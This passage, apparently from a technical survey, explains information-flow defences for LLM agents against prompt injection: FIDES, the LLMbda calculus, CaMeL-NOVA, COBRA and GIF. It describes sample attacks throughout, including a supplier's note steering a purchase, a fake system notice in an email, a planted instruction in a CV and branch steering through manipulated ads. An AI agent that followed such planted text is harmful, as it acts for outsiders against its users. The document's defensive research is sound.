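A follow-up paper, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), names the two basic policies. Under "trusted action", the agent may make a consequential call, such as a payment, only if it decided on the call in a trusted context and every argument that matters for safety is trusted. Under "permitted flow", the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Permitted flow alone doesn't stop a prompt injection, but it limits the damage, since the attacker can only get data sent to people who were already allowed to read it.

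Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if either the context is trusted or the recipient is on the data's list of readers. In a trusted context, the agent may therefore send a confidential file to someone who isn't on the list, because no outsider can have prompted the decision and the user presumably meant it.

With this simple planner, the conversation becomes U once the purchasing agent reads the four quotes with their notes, so the policy refuses every order. This prevents the agent from ordering from D because of its note, but also from ordering from A because of its price.

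In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a less drastic way to label replies. A program works out which messages influenced the model's reply, then generates the reply again from those messages alone. If the note made no real difference, the second reply gets a trusted label. Costa and colleagues mention this method but leave it out for simplicity. The method may also weaken the guarantee, since an outsider's text could influence which messages the program keeps.

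### Hiding the note from the planner

FIDES avoids the problem mainly by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation. If a tool returns data whose label would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can use the name as an argument in later tool calls, and FIDES fills in the contents just before the tool runs.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to forward this week's supplier notes to the production manager:

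```
read_notes()                                      -> stored as #notes_0
send_message(to="manager", message=#notes_0)
```

The model chooses both calls without access to the text of any note, so the decision to send and the recipient are T, although the message is U. If a note contains "send this to our sales team instead", the manager receives that sentence in the message, but it doesn't change where the message goes.

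Buying the part is harder, because somebody has to read the quotes. The model can ask FIDES to open the variable, but then the conversation becomes U and the policy refuses the order. It can also pass the variable to a second model that has no tools, an arrangement that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023 as the "Dual LLM pattern". The second model's answer goes into another variable:

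```
get_quotes()                                      -> stored as #quotes_0
query_llm("Which supplier is best?", #quotes_0)   -> stored as #answer_0
order(supplier=#answer_0)
```

The agent decides to place an order in a trusted context, but the supplier's name is untrusted (U), so the implicit flow from the note has become an explicit one. The company now has to choose a policy for that argument. If the policy requires a trusted name, the agent can't order. If the policy allows an untrusted name, D can use its note to persuade the second model, and the order goes to D. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for summaries. An email could cause the second model to return an empty summary, which a policy that requires trusted arguments would prevent.

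FIDES partly solves this by restricting the second model to a short answer, such as yes or no, so that the note has little influence. A person can also endorse the data. Kolluri and colleagues added this option to FIDES in an agent called Prudentia, which can ask the user to endorse a variable's contents when it opens the variable. In their example, an email lists ten things to do, each of which needs a consequential call, and the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But an employee who endorses D's note restores all its influence, so the employee, rather than the agent, now has to decide whether the note deserves any.

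### Testing FIDES against injections

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and an attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. Against a basic agent without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded. Against FIDES with its checks switched off, 21 succeeded, because the model sometimes opened variables and followed instructions it found there. With the checks on, no injection succeeded against FIDES or either of the simpler planners. AgentDojo's scoring still counted a few successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found, for example, that the policy had blocked the attacker's call in some cases and that the attack had only changed some text in others.

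The labels in this test were better than a company could expect. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. They therefore knew in advance where every attack would come from. The zero is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but the test doesn't show how often people would label fields correctly.

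In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the account's password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent received the amounts and dates as trusted data, while FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines in variables. The agent decided that a large amount looked suspicious and changed the password without opening any subject line. Costa and colleagues point out that this broke no rule, because the context was still trusted. But anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so an outsider might have been able to trigger the password change.

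Integrity labels deal with injections but not with the model's own mistakes. Costa and colleagues treat the user, the model and its configuration as trusted, and they note that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* recommends assuming that a mistake or an injection could make an agent do anything that a user's request could.

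### Why secrets get a weaker rule

A context label would also work for secrets. Once the agent had read something confidential, the system could refuse every later effect that an outsider could observe. Costa and colleagues reject this as too restrictive because it would essentially ban publicly visible tool calls after any call that might have read a secret. For example, an agent that had opened one confidential file could not then ask a supplier for a quote.

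They settle for *explicit secrecy*, a property that Schoepe, Balliu, Pierce and Sabelfeld defined in 2016. It rules out explicit flows of secrets but allows secrets to influence which tool the agent calls. Suppose an employee tells the purchasing agent to look up the company's secret price ceiling and, if it is under $9,000, to call a tool that sends all four suppliers a form letter asking for lower prices. The letter is the same every time and doesn't mention the ceiling, so the call is allowed. But a supplier who knows about the instruction can infer from the letter that the ceiling is under $9,000.

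The formal definition makes the gap precise. Treat each run as a path, meaning a particular sequence of tool calls, and let g be the function by which that path changes the stored data. Write d1 =L d2 if two sets of stored data have the same public part. Explicit secrecy requires, for every path that some run starting from d1 can take,

```
for all d2:   if d1 =L d2   then   g(d1) =L g(d2)
```

Under this definition, if the secrets had been different and the agent had taken the same path, the public results would have been the same. The form letter passes because sending it has the same public result whatever the ceiling is. But with a higher ceiling, the agent would have taken another path and sent no letter. The definition ignores that difference, while noninterference detects it by comparing the runs that would actually have happened.

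One yes-or-no call leaks little, but with 14 of them an agent could reveal any whole-dollar ceiling up to $16,383. Garby and colleagues doubt that explicit secrecy is worth much in a language where programs can pass functions around as data, because control flow can then leak information very efficiently. The compromise seems more reasonable in FIDES, as long as the integrity rule holds. An outsider would have to get the agent to make the 14 revealing calls, and the outsider's text can't do that if the calls need a trusted context. The remaining leaks are those the agent makes while doing what its user asked.

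### The guarantee in FIDES, early and late

The integrity guarantee differs between versions of the FIDES paper. In the May 2025 version, Costa and colleagues say they can enforce a combination of explicit secrecy and *safety*, meaning that a forbidden step never happens. They define explicit secrecy formally but state no matching theorem for integrity. The revised version has a noninterference guarantee for integrity and keeps explicit secrecy for confidentiality. Garby and colleagues describe FIDES as having these two guarantees and credit it with the first formal statements of what such tracking guarantees for an agent's planner.

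The two promises for integrity differ. A safety rule can ensure that the agent never makes a consequential call whose label is U. Noninterference means that the untrusted data made no difference to those calls, which is what the company cares about. For FIDES, the step from the first to the second is fairly short. Compare two runs that differ only in D's note:

1. Until the planner opens a variable, the conversation contains the same text in both runs. If the model always gives the same reply to the same conversation, it requests the same calls.
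2. The request to open a variable is one of those replies, so both runs open the same variable at the same point.
3. From then on the conversation is U in both runs, and the policy refuses every consequential call.

The two runs therefore make the same consequential calls, apart from any arguments that the policy allows to be untrusted. This conclusion depends on the note having no other way into the conversation, which is one reason a tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments. For example, if a note is too long to forward and the messaging tool returns an error, the error is also labeled U, and FIDES hides it. Endorsements and short answers from a second model are deliberate exceptions, and Costa and colleagues do not model timing leaks.

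### The LLMbda calculus

The guarantee for FIDES covers one kind of planner. Garby and colleagues wanted one for agent programs in general, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. They extended the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function, and called the result the LLMbda calculus (pronounced "L-L-Em-da"). It has three new operations:

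- `@e` sends the value of `e` to the model as the next prompt, adds the prompt and the response to the conversation, and returns the response as data or code.
- `fork e` runs `e` on a temporary copy of the conversation, then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

Each value has a label, and so does the conversation. A response's label is the join of the conversation's label and the prompt's. The context label rises inside a branch on labelled data, as it did in the trace. To handle a supplier's note, a program can fork the conversation, clear the copy and ask about the note there. The original conversation never contains the note, but the answer that comes back is still labelled U.

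Their main theorem is a form of noninterference. Write e0 ~k e1 if two programs are identical except for parts whose labels are not at or below level k. For integrity, k is "trusted", so the two programs differ only in their untrusted data. Then

```
if e0 ~k e1,  e0 finishes with conversation C0 and value V0,
          and e1 finishes with conversation C1 and value V1,
then C0 ~k C1 and V0 ~k V1
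```

Any part of the result that carries a trusted label must therefore be the same in both runs.

The theorem doesn't hold for every program, because programs can test labels. An ordering tool must test whether its arguments are trusted, and the result must itself count as trusted for the tool to base a policy on it. But if there are three or more levels, data at the middle level can determine whether something has the highest label, and testing for that label then reveals the middle-level data to the lowest level. Garby and colleagues prove the theorem for three classes of program: those without label tests, those with only one label besides the default, and those that use tests only in two restricted forms. One form is an assertion, which makes the program run forever if the test fails. The other gives its result a label at least as high as the one it tests for. A company that tracks only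 untrusted data has one label besides the default, so it can use ordinary tests. If it also tracks secrets, it needs the restricted forms.

Garby and colleagues wrote an interpreter for the language and tested it on a small attack. A user asked an agent to find the sender of the last email and send that person a meeting reminder, but the email contained a fake system notice saying that the meeting was off. An ordinary tool-calling agent sent a cancellation. In a safer version, based on other researchers' CaMeL design, the model wrote the whole program before the agent opened the email, and a separate conversation extracted the sender's address. This version sent the correct reminder, and the theorem implies that no other text in the email could have changed the reminder's subject or body.

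The theorem does not protect the address in this way, because the address comes from the email and is labeled U. The policy in this example requires only the subject and the body to be trusted, so a more cleverly written email might cause the reminder to go to the wrong person. The purchasing company has the same problem with `order(supplier=#answer_0)`, except that its untrusted argument, the supplier, is the whole decision.

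These proofs assume that the model is deterministic, meaning the same conversation always produces the same response. Most real models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on identical data might order from different suppliers. Garby and colleagues defend the assumption as the right way to ask what would have happened if only the untrusted data had been different. A fuller theory would compare probabilities and require that D's note not change the chance of an order from D. They leave that to future work. They also defer handling data that arrives through outside tools, because their formal model puts all data in the program from the start.

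The theorem also applies only when both runs finish. Garby and colleagues explain why with a program that branches on a secret, and the same thing can happen with a supplier's note:

```
let urgent = {U}:true in
let _ = @"Buy from supplier A." in
let _ = if urgent then @"Buy from supplier D instead." else () in
@"Which supplier should get the order?"
```

If the language raised the conversation's label inside the branch, an urgent note would produce the answer "D" with the label U, and any other note would produce "A" with the label T. A check for trusted orders would then let through either A's order or no order, depending on the note. The language therefore forbids prompting a trusted conversation from inside an untrusted branch. With an urgent note, the program stops with an error at the third line, and with any other note, it still returns "A" with the label T.

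The theorem doesn't rule this out, because one of the two runs never finishes. Askarov, Hunt, Sabelfeld and Sands showed in 2008 that a program that produces output as it runs can leak more than one bit in this way. In the purchasing example, one bit is enough to do harm, because the note can stop the order from A even though it can't move the order to D.

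## The case for letting a limited amount of influence through

An agent that looks for the best offer has to let the offers affect its choice. Noninterference forbids this unless the company endorses the prices first. Delivery dates, stock levels and warranty terms raise the same problem, because the suppliers write those too.

A more permissive approach is to allow some influence but limit it. Security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because many ordinary programs also need exceptions to noninterference.

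### Who controls the exceptions

A login page has to reveal a little about a secret whenever it rejects a password, because the user learns that the real password is different. Researchers call a deliberate release of secret data *declassification*. The matching exception for integrity is *endorsement*, which deliberately allows untrusted data to influence trusted data.

An attacker who gains control of such an exception can abuse it. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, therefore proposed a condition on programs that release secrets: attackers must not be able to affect what the program releases or whether it releases anything. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a program of two lines:

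```
if x then y := declassify(z)
else skip
```

Here z is secret and y is public. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases z, and one who can copy another secret into z controls what it releases. The release is robust only if attackers can do neither.

To state this exactly, let run(M, a) be what an attacker observes when the program starts from memory M and the attacker carries out attack a. For all memories M1 and M2 and all attacks a and a', robustness requires

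```
if    run(M1, a)  looks the same as  run(M2, a)
then  run(M1, a') looks the same as  run(M2, a')
```

If an attacker can't tell two possible secrets apart with one attack, they can't do it with any other. An attacker who interferes therefore learns no more than one who only watches, so the owner can review what the program releases when nobody attacks it, without having to imagine every possible attack.

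Costa and colleagues point out that the FIDES rule requiring a trusted context for consequential calls is a form of robust declassification when the system doesn't also check who receives the data.

The condition also applies to what a program trusts. A supplier may name a price, but it shouldn't be able to decide which of its statements the company trusts.

### Conditions for endorsement

Robust declassification is too strict for some reasonable programs. Myers and colleagues describe a business that sells information and lets each customer choose which of two secret items to buy. The customer controls what the program releases, which robust declassification forbids, but the seller doesn't care which item the customer picks as long as the customer pays.

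To allow this, Myers and colleagues add an `endorse` operation that marks the customer's choice as trusted. They relax the condition to *qualified robustness*, which treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything. Endorsing a value therefore amounts to a promise that the owner doesn't mind which value the attacker picks.

The purchasing company can probably make that promise about prices. A supplier that quotes $8,000 to win the order gets paid $8,000, so a misleadingly low price hurts the supplier. The company can't make the same promise about a claim in D's note that the other three suppliers are out of stock, because D loses nothing by making the claim and could win the order with it.

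Myers and colleagues also forbid endorsement inside a branch that an attacker controls. Otherwise a program could check D's note for the word "urgent" and endorse D's delivery date only if the word was there, which would let D decide whether the company trusted the date.

A program can also test a value before trusting it. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, call this *checked endorsement*. In their example, a server keeps new data secret until a certain time, and the person requesting the data supplies the time of the request. Someone who gives a false time could get the data early. If the server first checks that the stated time is in the past, the server can safely endorse that time.

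The company's checks on each quoted price work the same way, but it can't test the claim that "only D can deliver by Friday" unless it gets delivery information from a source other than D's note.

Askarov and Myers also found that, under the older definitions, a program that never finished satisfied robust declassification automatically, even if it leaked secrets while running, so the definitions did not cover servers. The two replaced those definitions with conditions based on what an attacker can learn and what the attacker can change as the program runs.

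Declassification and endorsement conflict when one program uses both. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) explains that strictly enforcing robust declassification means prohibiting endorsement, because endorsed data may influence later releases. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) resolves the conflict by letting endorsed data influence later exceptions while excluding untrusted data that has not been endorsed. Under such a rule, A's endorsed price could help determine which supplier gets the order, but D's note could not.

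The source of an endorsed value matters as well. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives the example of a sealed-bid auction in which Alice and Bob each submit a bid and the auction program endorses both. If the program's labels allow Bob's bid to be "Alice's bid plus one", Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. He can do this without reading Alice's bid, as long as he can submit a value computed from it.

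A condition called *transparent endorsement* prevents this by letting a program endorse a value only if the person who supplied it could already read everything that went into it. An agent that negotiates with several suppliers in one conversation would need a similar rule. Without one, D could offer "a dollar less than the lowest quote" and get the order at $8,999. That price would pass every check on numbers, even though D never had to compete by naming its own price.

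### Short answers from an isolated model

When FIDES passes untrusted text to a second, isolated model, the planner can specify what type of answer that model may return. *Constrained decoding* then prevents the isolated model from generating anything else.

Costa and colleagues order these types by how much information they can carry:

```
bool  ⊑  enum["a", "b", "c"]  ⊑  string
```

A `bool` is a yes or no, an `enum` is one item from a fixed list, and a `string` is any text. FIDES adds the type to the data's label, so a policy can allow an untrusted `bool` where it would block an untrusted `string`.

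Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can handle this in five steps:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES hides them in a variable.
2. The isolated model reads them and answers yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The planner opens that answer and learns nothing else about the emails.
4. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the meeting's details into a fixed form, which FIDES also hides.
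5. The planner passes the hidden form to the calendar tool.

Someone who wrote one of the emails can cause a "yes" and choose the details of the meeting, but can't easily make the planner forward a confidential file, because the word "yes" contains no instructions. Costa and colleagues concede that the plan breaks a strict rule against basing tool calls on untrusted data. They suggest a looser policy for this case because a yes or no is unlikely to carry a prompt injection.

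The purchasing agent could ask an isolated model to answer "A", "B", "C", "D" or "none". A choice among five answers carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. This would stop D's note from making the planner email the payroll files to D. But the note could still cost the company $900 just by changing the answer from "A" to "D".

The successful AgentDojo results for FIDES don't show how well constrained decoding works. Costa and colleagues left it out of the planner they evaluated because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it.

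### Plans written before the agent reads anything

A planner can also restrict an agent by listing, before the agent reads any outside text, every action it might take. *Camels can use computers too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to computer-use agents, which look at a screen and click and type as a person would. Its system, CaMeL-NOVA, builds on the CaMeL design.

The planner in CaMeL-NOVA knows the user's request but never sees the screen. It therefore has to write branches for whatever the screen might show, such as a login page, a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. A typical branch works as follows:

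1. An isolated vision model describes the current screen.
2. An isolated language model compares the description with a condition from the plan, such as "is a cookie banner visible?", and returns true or false.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, uses that result to pick a branch and carries out the clicks or typing in it.

The result is *control-flow integrity*, which means that the agent performs only actions in the plan. Text on a web page, for example, can't add an instruction to email someone a password.

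Plans of this kind are long. Foerster and colleagues compared plans for AgentDojo, where agents call tools with clear names and arguments, with plans for computer tasks:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer tasks, general prompt | Computer tasks, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

Roughly half the steps in a plan for a computer task are fallbacks that a given run never uses, but they're still worth writing. Foerster and colleagues tested the plans on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. On 60 of these tasks, with a small vision model called UI-TARS, the longer plans succeeded within three attempts on 35, while plans from the general prompt succeeded on 11.

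With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, CaMeL-NOVA completed 31 of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. Foerster and colleagues describe the five-attempt result as retaining 57% of the larger model's performance.

Results on the full benchmark look better, but they also depend on the number of attempts. CaMeL-NOVA with UI-TARS reached 29.0% within three attempts, compared with 24.4% for UI-TARS without a separate planner. Both percentages appear to include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default. On its first attempt, CaMeL-NOVA completed 51 of the other 339 tasks, while UI-TARS alone seems to have completed 60.

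Writing the plan once saves tokens, the word fragments that models process. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the planner the full history at every step. On the 60-task set, the two versions performed about equally well within five attempts.

### Branch steering

Even with control-flow integrity, the isolated models' answers determine which branch the agent takes, and those models read untrusted text and images. *Branch steering* means manipulating what an agent observes so that it takes a harmful branch already in an approved plan.

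The four-line purchasing program is open to this, since D's note can win the order without adding anything to the program.

Foerster and colleagues showed that such attacks work against CaMeL-NOVA. In their tests, manipulated advertisements could send the agent to a website the attacker chose, even though the agent performed only planned actions. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code did not reliably stop the attacks, nor did asking an independent model for a second opinion. Narrow checks missed other kinds of deception, and broader ones interrupted legitimate work.

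A fixed plan still has advantages. An attacker can use only the actions in it, and usually has to deceive the agent several times to redirect a specialized task such as a bank transfer. A person can also read the plan before it runs, so an employee reviewing the purchasing program might well ask why the word "urgent" decides which supplier gets the order.

### How COBRA limits each branch

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, try to make the available branches less dangerous. Their system, COBRA, attaches limits to every branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. It doesn't apply them to clicks, because the same click might open a preview on one page and submit a payment on another. COBRA instead checks the web request or MCP call that the agent sends out. It works in four steps:

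1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
2. If the program needs a security-critical value that no trusted source can supply, the planner asks the user for it. It also asks if the agent's permission to act depends on a condition that only untrusted text could establish.
3. A trusted model lists the destinations, tools and arguments that each branch may use.
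4. As the agent runs, two gateways compare its outgoing requests with the limits for the current branch. Nested branches combine their limits, and permissions expire when the agent leaves a branch.

These limits are more precise when COBRA has an approved *sitemap*, which lists a website's operations and their fields. Without one, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts, but a sitemap lets it also check what the agent does there. The WASP benchmark included 19 attacks that changed a web request. When COBRA had no sitemaps, 14 of them succeeded because they used a site that the agent was allowed to visit. With sitemaps, none succeeded.

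Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench to measure branch steering. The benchmark has 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and clinical dosage adjustments. Testing some tasks in several configurations gives 199 attack cases and 138 cases without an attack. For each task, the researchers specified a harmful outcome in advance and used the recorded actions to check whether it happened.

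The attack cases fall into nine groups, each aimed at one of COBRA's protections. Zingrillo and colleagues ran each group with the relevant protection on and then off. The two comparison agents, CaMeL-NOVA and a ReAct agent, lack features such as MCP calls, so the researchers could run only 74 of the attacks on both. ReAct is a common design in which a single model looks at the screen, reasons and picks the next action.

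| Agent | Attack cases | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 74 | 67 (90.5%) |
| CaMeL-NOVA | 74 | 65 (87.8%) |
| COBRA with the targeted protection off | 199 | 174 (87.4%) |
| Complete COBRA | 199 | 0 (0%) |

COBRA retained 97% of benign utility, the ability to complete tasks when nobody attacks. It blocked legitimate actions in 4 of the 138 attack-free cases.

CaMeL-NOVA did barely better than ReAct, so on these tasks a fixed plan offered almost no protection without limits on its branches. COBRA's zero is impressive, but its designers also built the benchmark and chose attacks to exercise its particular protections. The result is good evidence that COBRA's limits exclude the outcomes they are meant to exclude. The test also counts an agent as secure if it stops without finishing its task.

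A model writes the limits, and it can get them wrong. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote the correct limits for 30 cases and compared them with COBRA's. In 28 cases, COBRA's limits gave the right answer on every test. Of the other two, one blocked an authorized operation and one allowed an unauthorized operation.

On four benchmarks from other researchers, COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. Thirteen of the 23 misses involved a dishonest server that received an ordinary tool call and then did something harmful. COBRA could not catch these because the harmful call was identical to the legitimate one.

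COBRA also makes capable agents less useful. Zingrillo and colleagues gave agents up to five attempts at 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld with additional tools. COBRA completed 133 with GPT-5 as the planner and UI-TARS operating the computer, compared with 85 for UI-TARS alone. That comparison favors COBRA because it adds GPT-5, a much stronger model. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 140 tasks, while an ordinary ReAct agent using the same model completed 184. With Kimi K2.5, COBRA completed 92 and the ReAct agent completed 152.

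Much of this loss comes from planning without seeing the screen. Writing five plans and merging them into a single program with more fallbacks partly remedies this. It let COBRA complete, on the first attempt, 27 of 55 tasks that had previously taken it two to five attempts.

### Measuring influence inside the model

Limits on answers and branches don't show whether D's note made a difference. In *GIF* (Geometric Information Flow), Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) try to measure how strongly each part of a model's input affects its output.

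In one example, a hiring agent is told to recommend only candidates with at least five years of professional Python and machine-learning experience. One applicant has two years of JavaScript and some Python, but the CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the applicant anyway at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow into the recommendation to the planted instruction, 27 bits to the company's instructions and 16 bits to the remaining neutral text.

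FIDES limits the number of possible answers, so a yes or no carries at most one bit. GIF instead calculates its bits by estimating how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. GIF considers how adding a little random noise to the embeddings of one passage, and changing nothing else, would affect the probabilities of the next token. If they barely changed, the passage would have little influence.

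Let U be the noise, τ its variance and Y the next token. Štorek and colleagues define the flow as the *mutual information* I(U; Y), which measures how much the token reveals about the noise. Computing this exactly would take too long for a large model, so they use a simpler formula:

```
GIF = ½ log det(I + τM),    where M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J
```

In this formula, I is the identity matrix. J describes how the model's internal state responds to small changes in the passage, W converts that state into a score for each possible next token, and F describes how the probabilities respond to the scores. M combines J, W and F to measure how far a change in the passage moves the probabilities. In practice, the system estimates the sum of M's diagonal entries from a few random samples and uses it as a substitute that takes less computation.

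Their main theorem shows that the formula doesn't underestimate the true flow when the noise is small enough:

```
I(U; Y)  ≤  GIF + o(τ)    as τ approaches 0
```

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The theorem assumes that the model behaves almost linearly near the given prompt. Štorek and colleagues proved it in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Their proof also assumes an accuracy guarantee from earlier work for the random sampling. It establishes the theorem under these assumptions but doesn't verify any deployed model.

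The company needs to know what the agent would have done with a different note or no note. Replacing or removing the note is a much larger change than adding a little noise, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

The formula shows how the two questions can have different answers. Suppose the next token must be either "A" or "D", and the model gives "D" a probability of p. F is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. A note that raises p to almost 1 could therefore have a very low GIF score, even if the model would have picked "A" without it. Because F is the same for every passage in the prompt, GIF may still rank the passages correctly when their scores in bits are misleadingly low.

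The experiments mostly use such rankings. Štorek and colleagues tested six open-weight models on two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and MSB, and on AgentDAM, which tests for privacy leaks. They measured whether GIF ranked planted instructions or private data higher in runs where the agent broke the rules. The table gives the average chance that a run where the agent broke the rules scored higher than a run where it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each score used the 50 most influential tokens. RTBAS is an earlier method based on attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token.

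| Benchmark | GIF | RTBAS |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | 0.75 | 0.57 |

GIF did clearly better than RTBAS on average, but it did much worse on privacy leaks than on injections. The scoring also relied on the benchmarks' record of which text was planted or private. A company wouldn't have that record, so the results show that GIF can find influential text, not that it can recognize an attack.

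For recognition, Štorek and colleagues gave a language model the one to three most influential passages and asked it to allow or deny each action. The model scored 0.97 to 1.22 times as high as it did when reading the entire run. With one passage, it used 27% to 37% as many tokens on the injection benchmarks. Computing GIF with a 0.6-billion-parameter model instead of a much larger one barely reduced detection, so a company might be able to use the method with a commercial model whose internals it can't access.

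The extra judge is necessary because influence can be proper. A's price of $9,000 should strongly affect the order, so a simple cap on influence from the quotes would block good purchases along with bad ones. GIF could show a reviewer that the word "urgent" affected the order more than all four prices did, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether it should have.

### Buying the part under these limits

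Suppose an employee writes "order from A unless only D can deliver by Friday". A planner that branches on the quotes might produce this program, with limits of the kind COBRA would add:

```
if check(quotes, "only D can deliver by Friday"):
    order(supplier="D")     # limit: supplier D, up to $10,000
else:
    order(supplier="A")     # limit: supplier A, up to $10,000
```

D's note can't send the money to an unknown account or raise the price to $15,000. But if the note contains a false claim that A is out of stock, the check may return true and the agent may order from D for $9,900. That order complies with every limit on its branch. Zingrillo and colleagues state that COBRA's checks on requests don't establish whether a branch condition is true. The checks also don't count operations across permitted requests, so two identical orders could both pass.

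COBRA's planner is supposed to notice that the condition depends on what the suppliers say, and to ask the employee before committing to the plan. If the employee then phones A and confirms that the part is in stock, the call disproves D's claim, and the employee has also done the checking that the job required.

Zingrillo and colleagues tested what happens after such questions on 11 tasks with a missing value, such as a delivery address. When a simulated user supplied the value, COBRA completed 10 of the 11 tasks when there was no attack and stopped all 11 attacks. When the user instead told COBRA to use the record on file, it stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks. They note that this experiment doesn't show that COBRA can reliably verify factual conditions.

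If an employee instead writes "buy from whichever of the four you think is best", the plan can permit all four suppliers, and an order from D is authorized. COBRA's definition of branch steering requires an outcome outside the user's authorization, so spending an unnecessary $900 doesn't count as a violation. The company can therefore learn little about this purchase from COBRA's perfect score on STEER-Bench.

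Even the spending limit depends on how the website works. If the checkout request contains only a supplier and a part number, COBRA would have to read the price from the screen, where it may not reliably tell the real price from one in an advertisement. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that in that case COBRA can't enforce a firm limit on the total.

The company can reduce D's influence further by endorsing less. It could accept only a price, a stock level and a delivery date from each supplier, in fixed fields, and rely on each supplier only for information about itself. D could then no longer claim that A had run out of stock, but it could still promise a delivery date it couldn't meet. A contractual penalty for late delivery would discourage such promises, much as the obligation to honor a quoted price discourages false quotes.

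An ordinary program could then pick the cheapest supplier that promises delivery by Friday, without a model reading the notes. But a note might describe a safety defect in A's part. If the company wants the agent to take that into account, the agent has to read the notes, including any that D writes.

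## The case for checking the decision itself

If the agent has to read D's note, the company needs a way to tell a sound decision from one that the note distorted, and checks on tool calls can't provide it. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that a definition of agent security therefore has to cover the agent's judgment as well as its tool calls.

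They compare an agent to a compiler. A compiler is correct if the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes, and the CompCert project proved this for a realistic C compiler. For an agent, the user's request plays the part of the source program. Qu and colleagues say an agent carries out that request faithfully if it has four properties:

- *Instruction integrity*: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user, not to text that someone planted in an email.
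- *Data flow integrity*: sensitive data, such as a password, never reaches a tool argument that would send it somewhere unauthorized.
- *Tool integrity*: each tool does what its documentation describes and nothing else. An image generator that also copies the user's login keys fails this test.
- *Judgment integrity*: untrusted data doesn't distort the agent's reasoning.

### The definition of judgment integrity

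Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data that the agent must read, and J(q, d) the decision it reaches. Let δ be some text that an outsider adds to d, and write d ⊕ δ for the data with that addition. Judgment integrity requires

```
J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)     for every task-irrelevant δ
```

An addition is task-irrelevant if it doesn't change the answer that a correct reasoner would give.

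In the main example, a user asks an agent to review a scientific paper. The paper contains a sentence claiming that leading experts consider it the best work in its field. The sentence adds nothing to the paper's technical contribution, so the agent should give the same score with or without it. If the sentence raises the score, the agent has still made only the calls its user wanted.

Judgment integrity is a weaker requirement than noninterference, which would forbid any change in the paper from affecting the score. Under judgment integrity, a better proof can still raise the score, and supplier A can still lose the order by raising its price.

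Qu and colleagues rated 11 existing defenses by analyzing their designs. "Full" means that the defense provably enforces the property, and "partial" means that it has a relevant mechanism that an attacker could get around. Six of the 11 show the range:

| Defense | Method | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Plans calls from the user's request alone and tracks data | Full | Full | None | None |
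| DRIFT | Plans calls, then has a model review departures from the plan | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| TaskShield | Has a model compare each call with the user's goal | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| PromptArmor | Has a model remove planted instructions from the input | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| NemoClaw | Runs the agent in a sandbox | None | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw | Isolates tools, limits their rights and filters content | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

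None of the 11 defenses earned a full rating for judgment, and six didn't earn even a partial one. The other five try to detect or clean up suspicious text. CaMeL can protect a tool's name and arguments by separating them from untrusted data, but it can't separate a paper from the decision about that paper, because the decision has to be based on what the paper says.

### Who decides what is irrelevant?

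The formula depends on someone sorting relevant additions from irrelevant ones. Suppose D's note claims that A's part has a safety defect. If the claim is true, a correct reasoner would avoid A. If it is false, a reasoner who knows the facts would still buy from A, so the claim is irrelevant and the agent must ignore it. But the note is worded the same in both cases, so an agent with no other source of information can't tell whether to ignore it.

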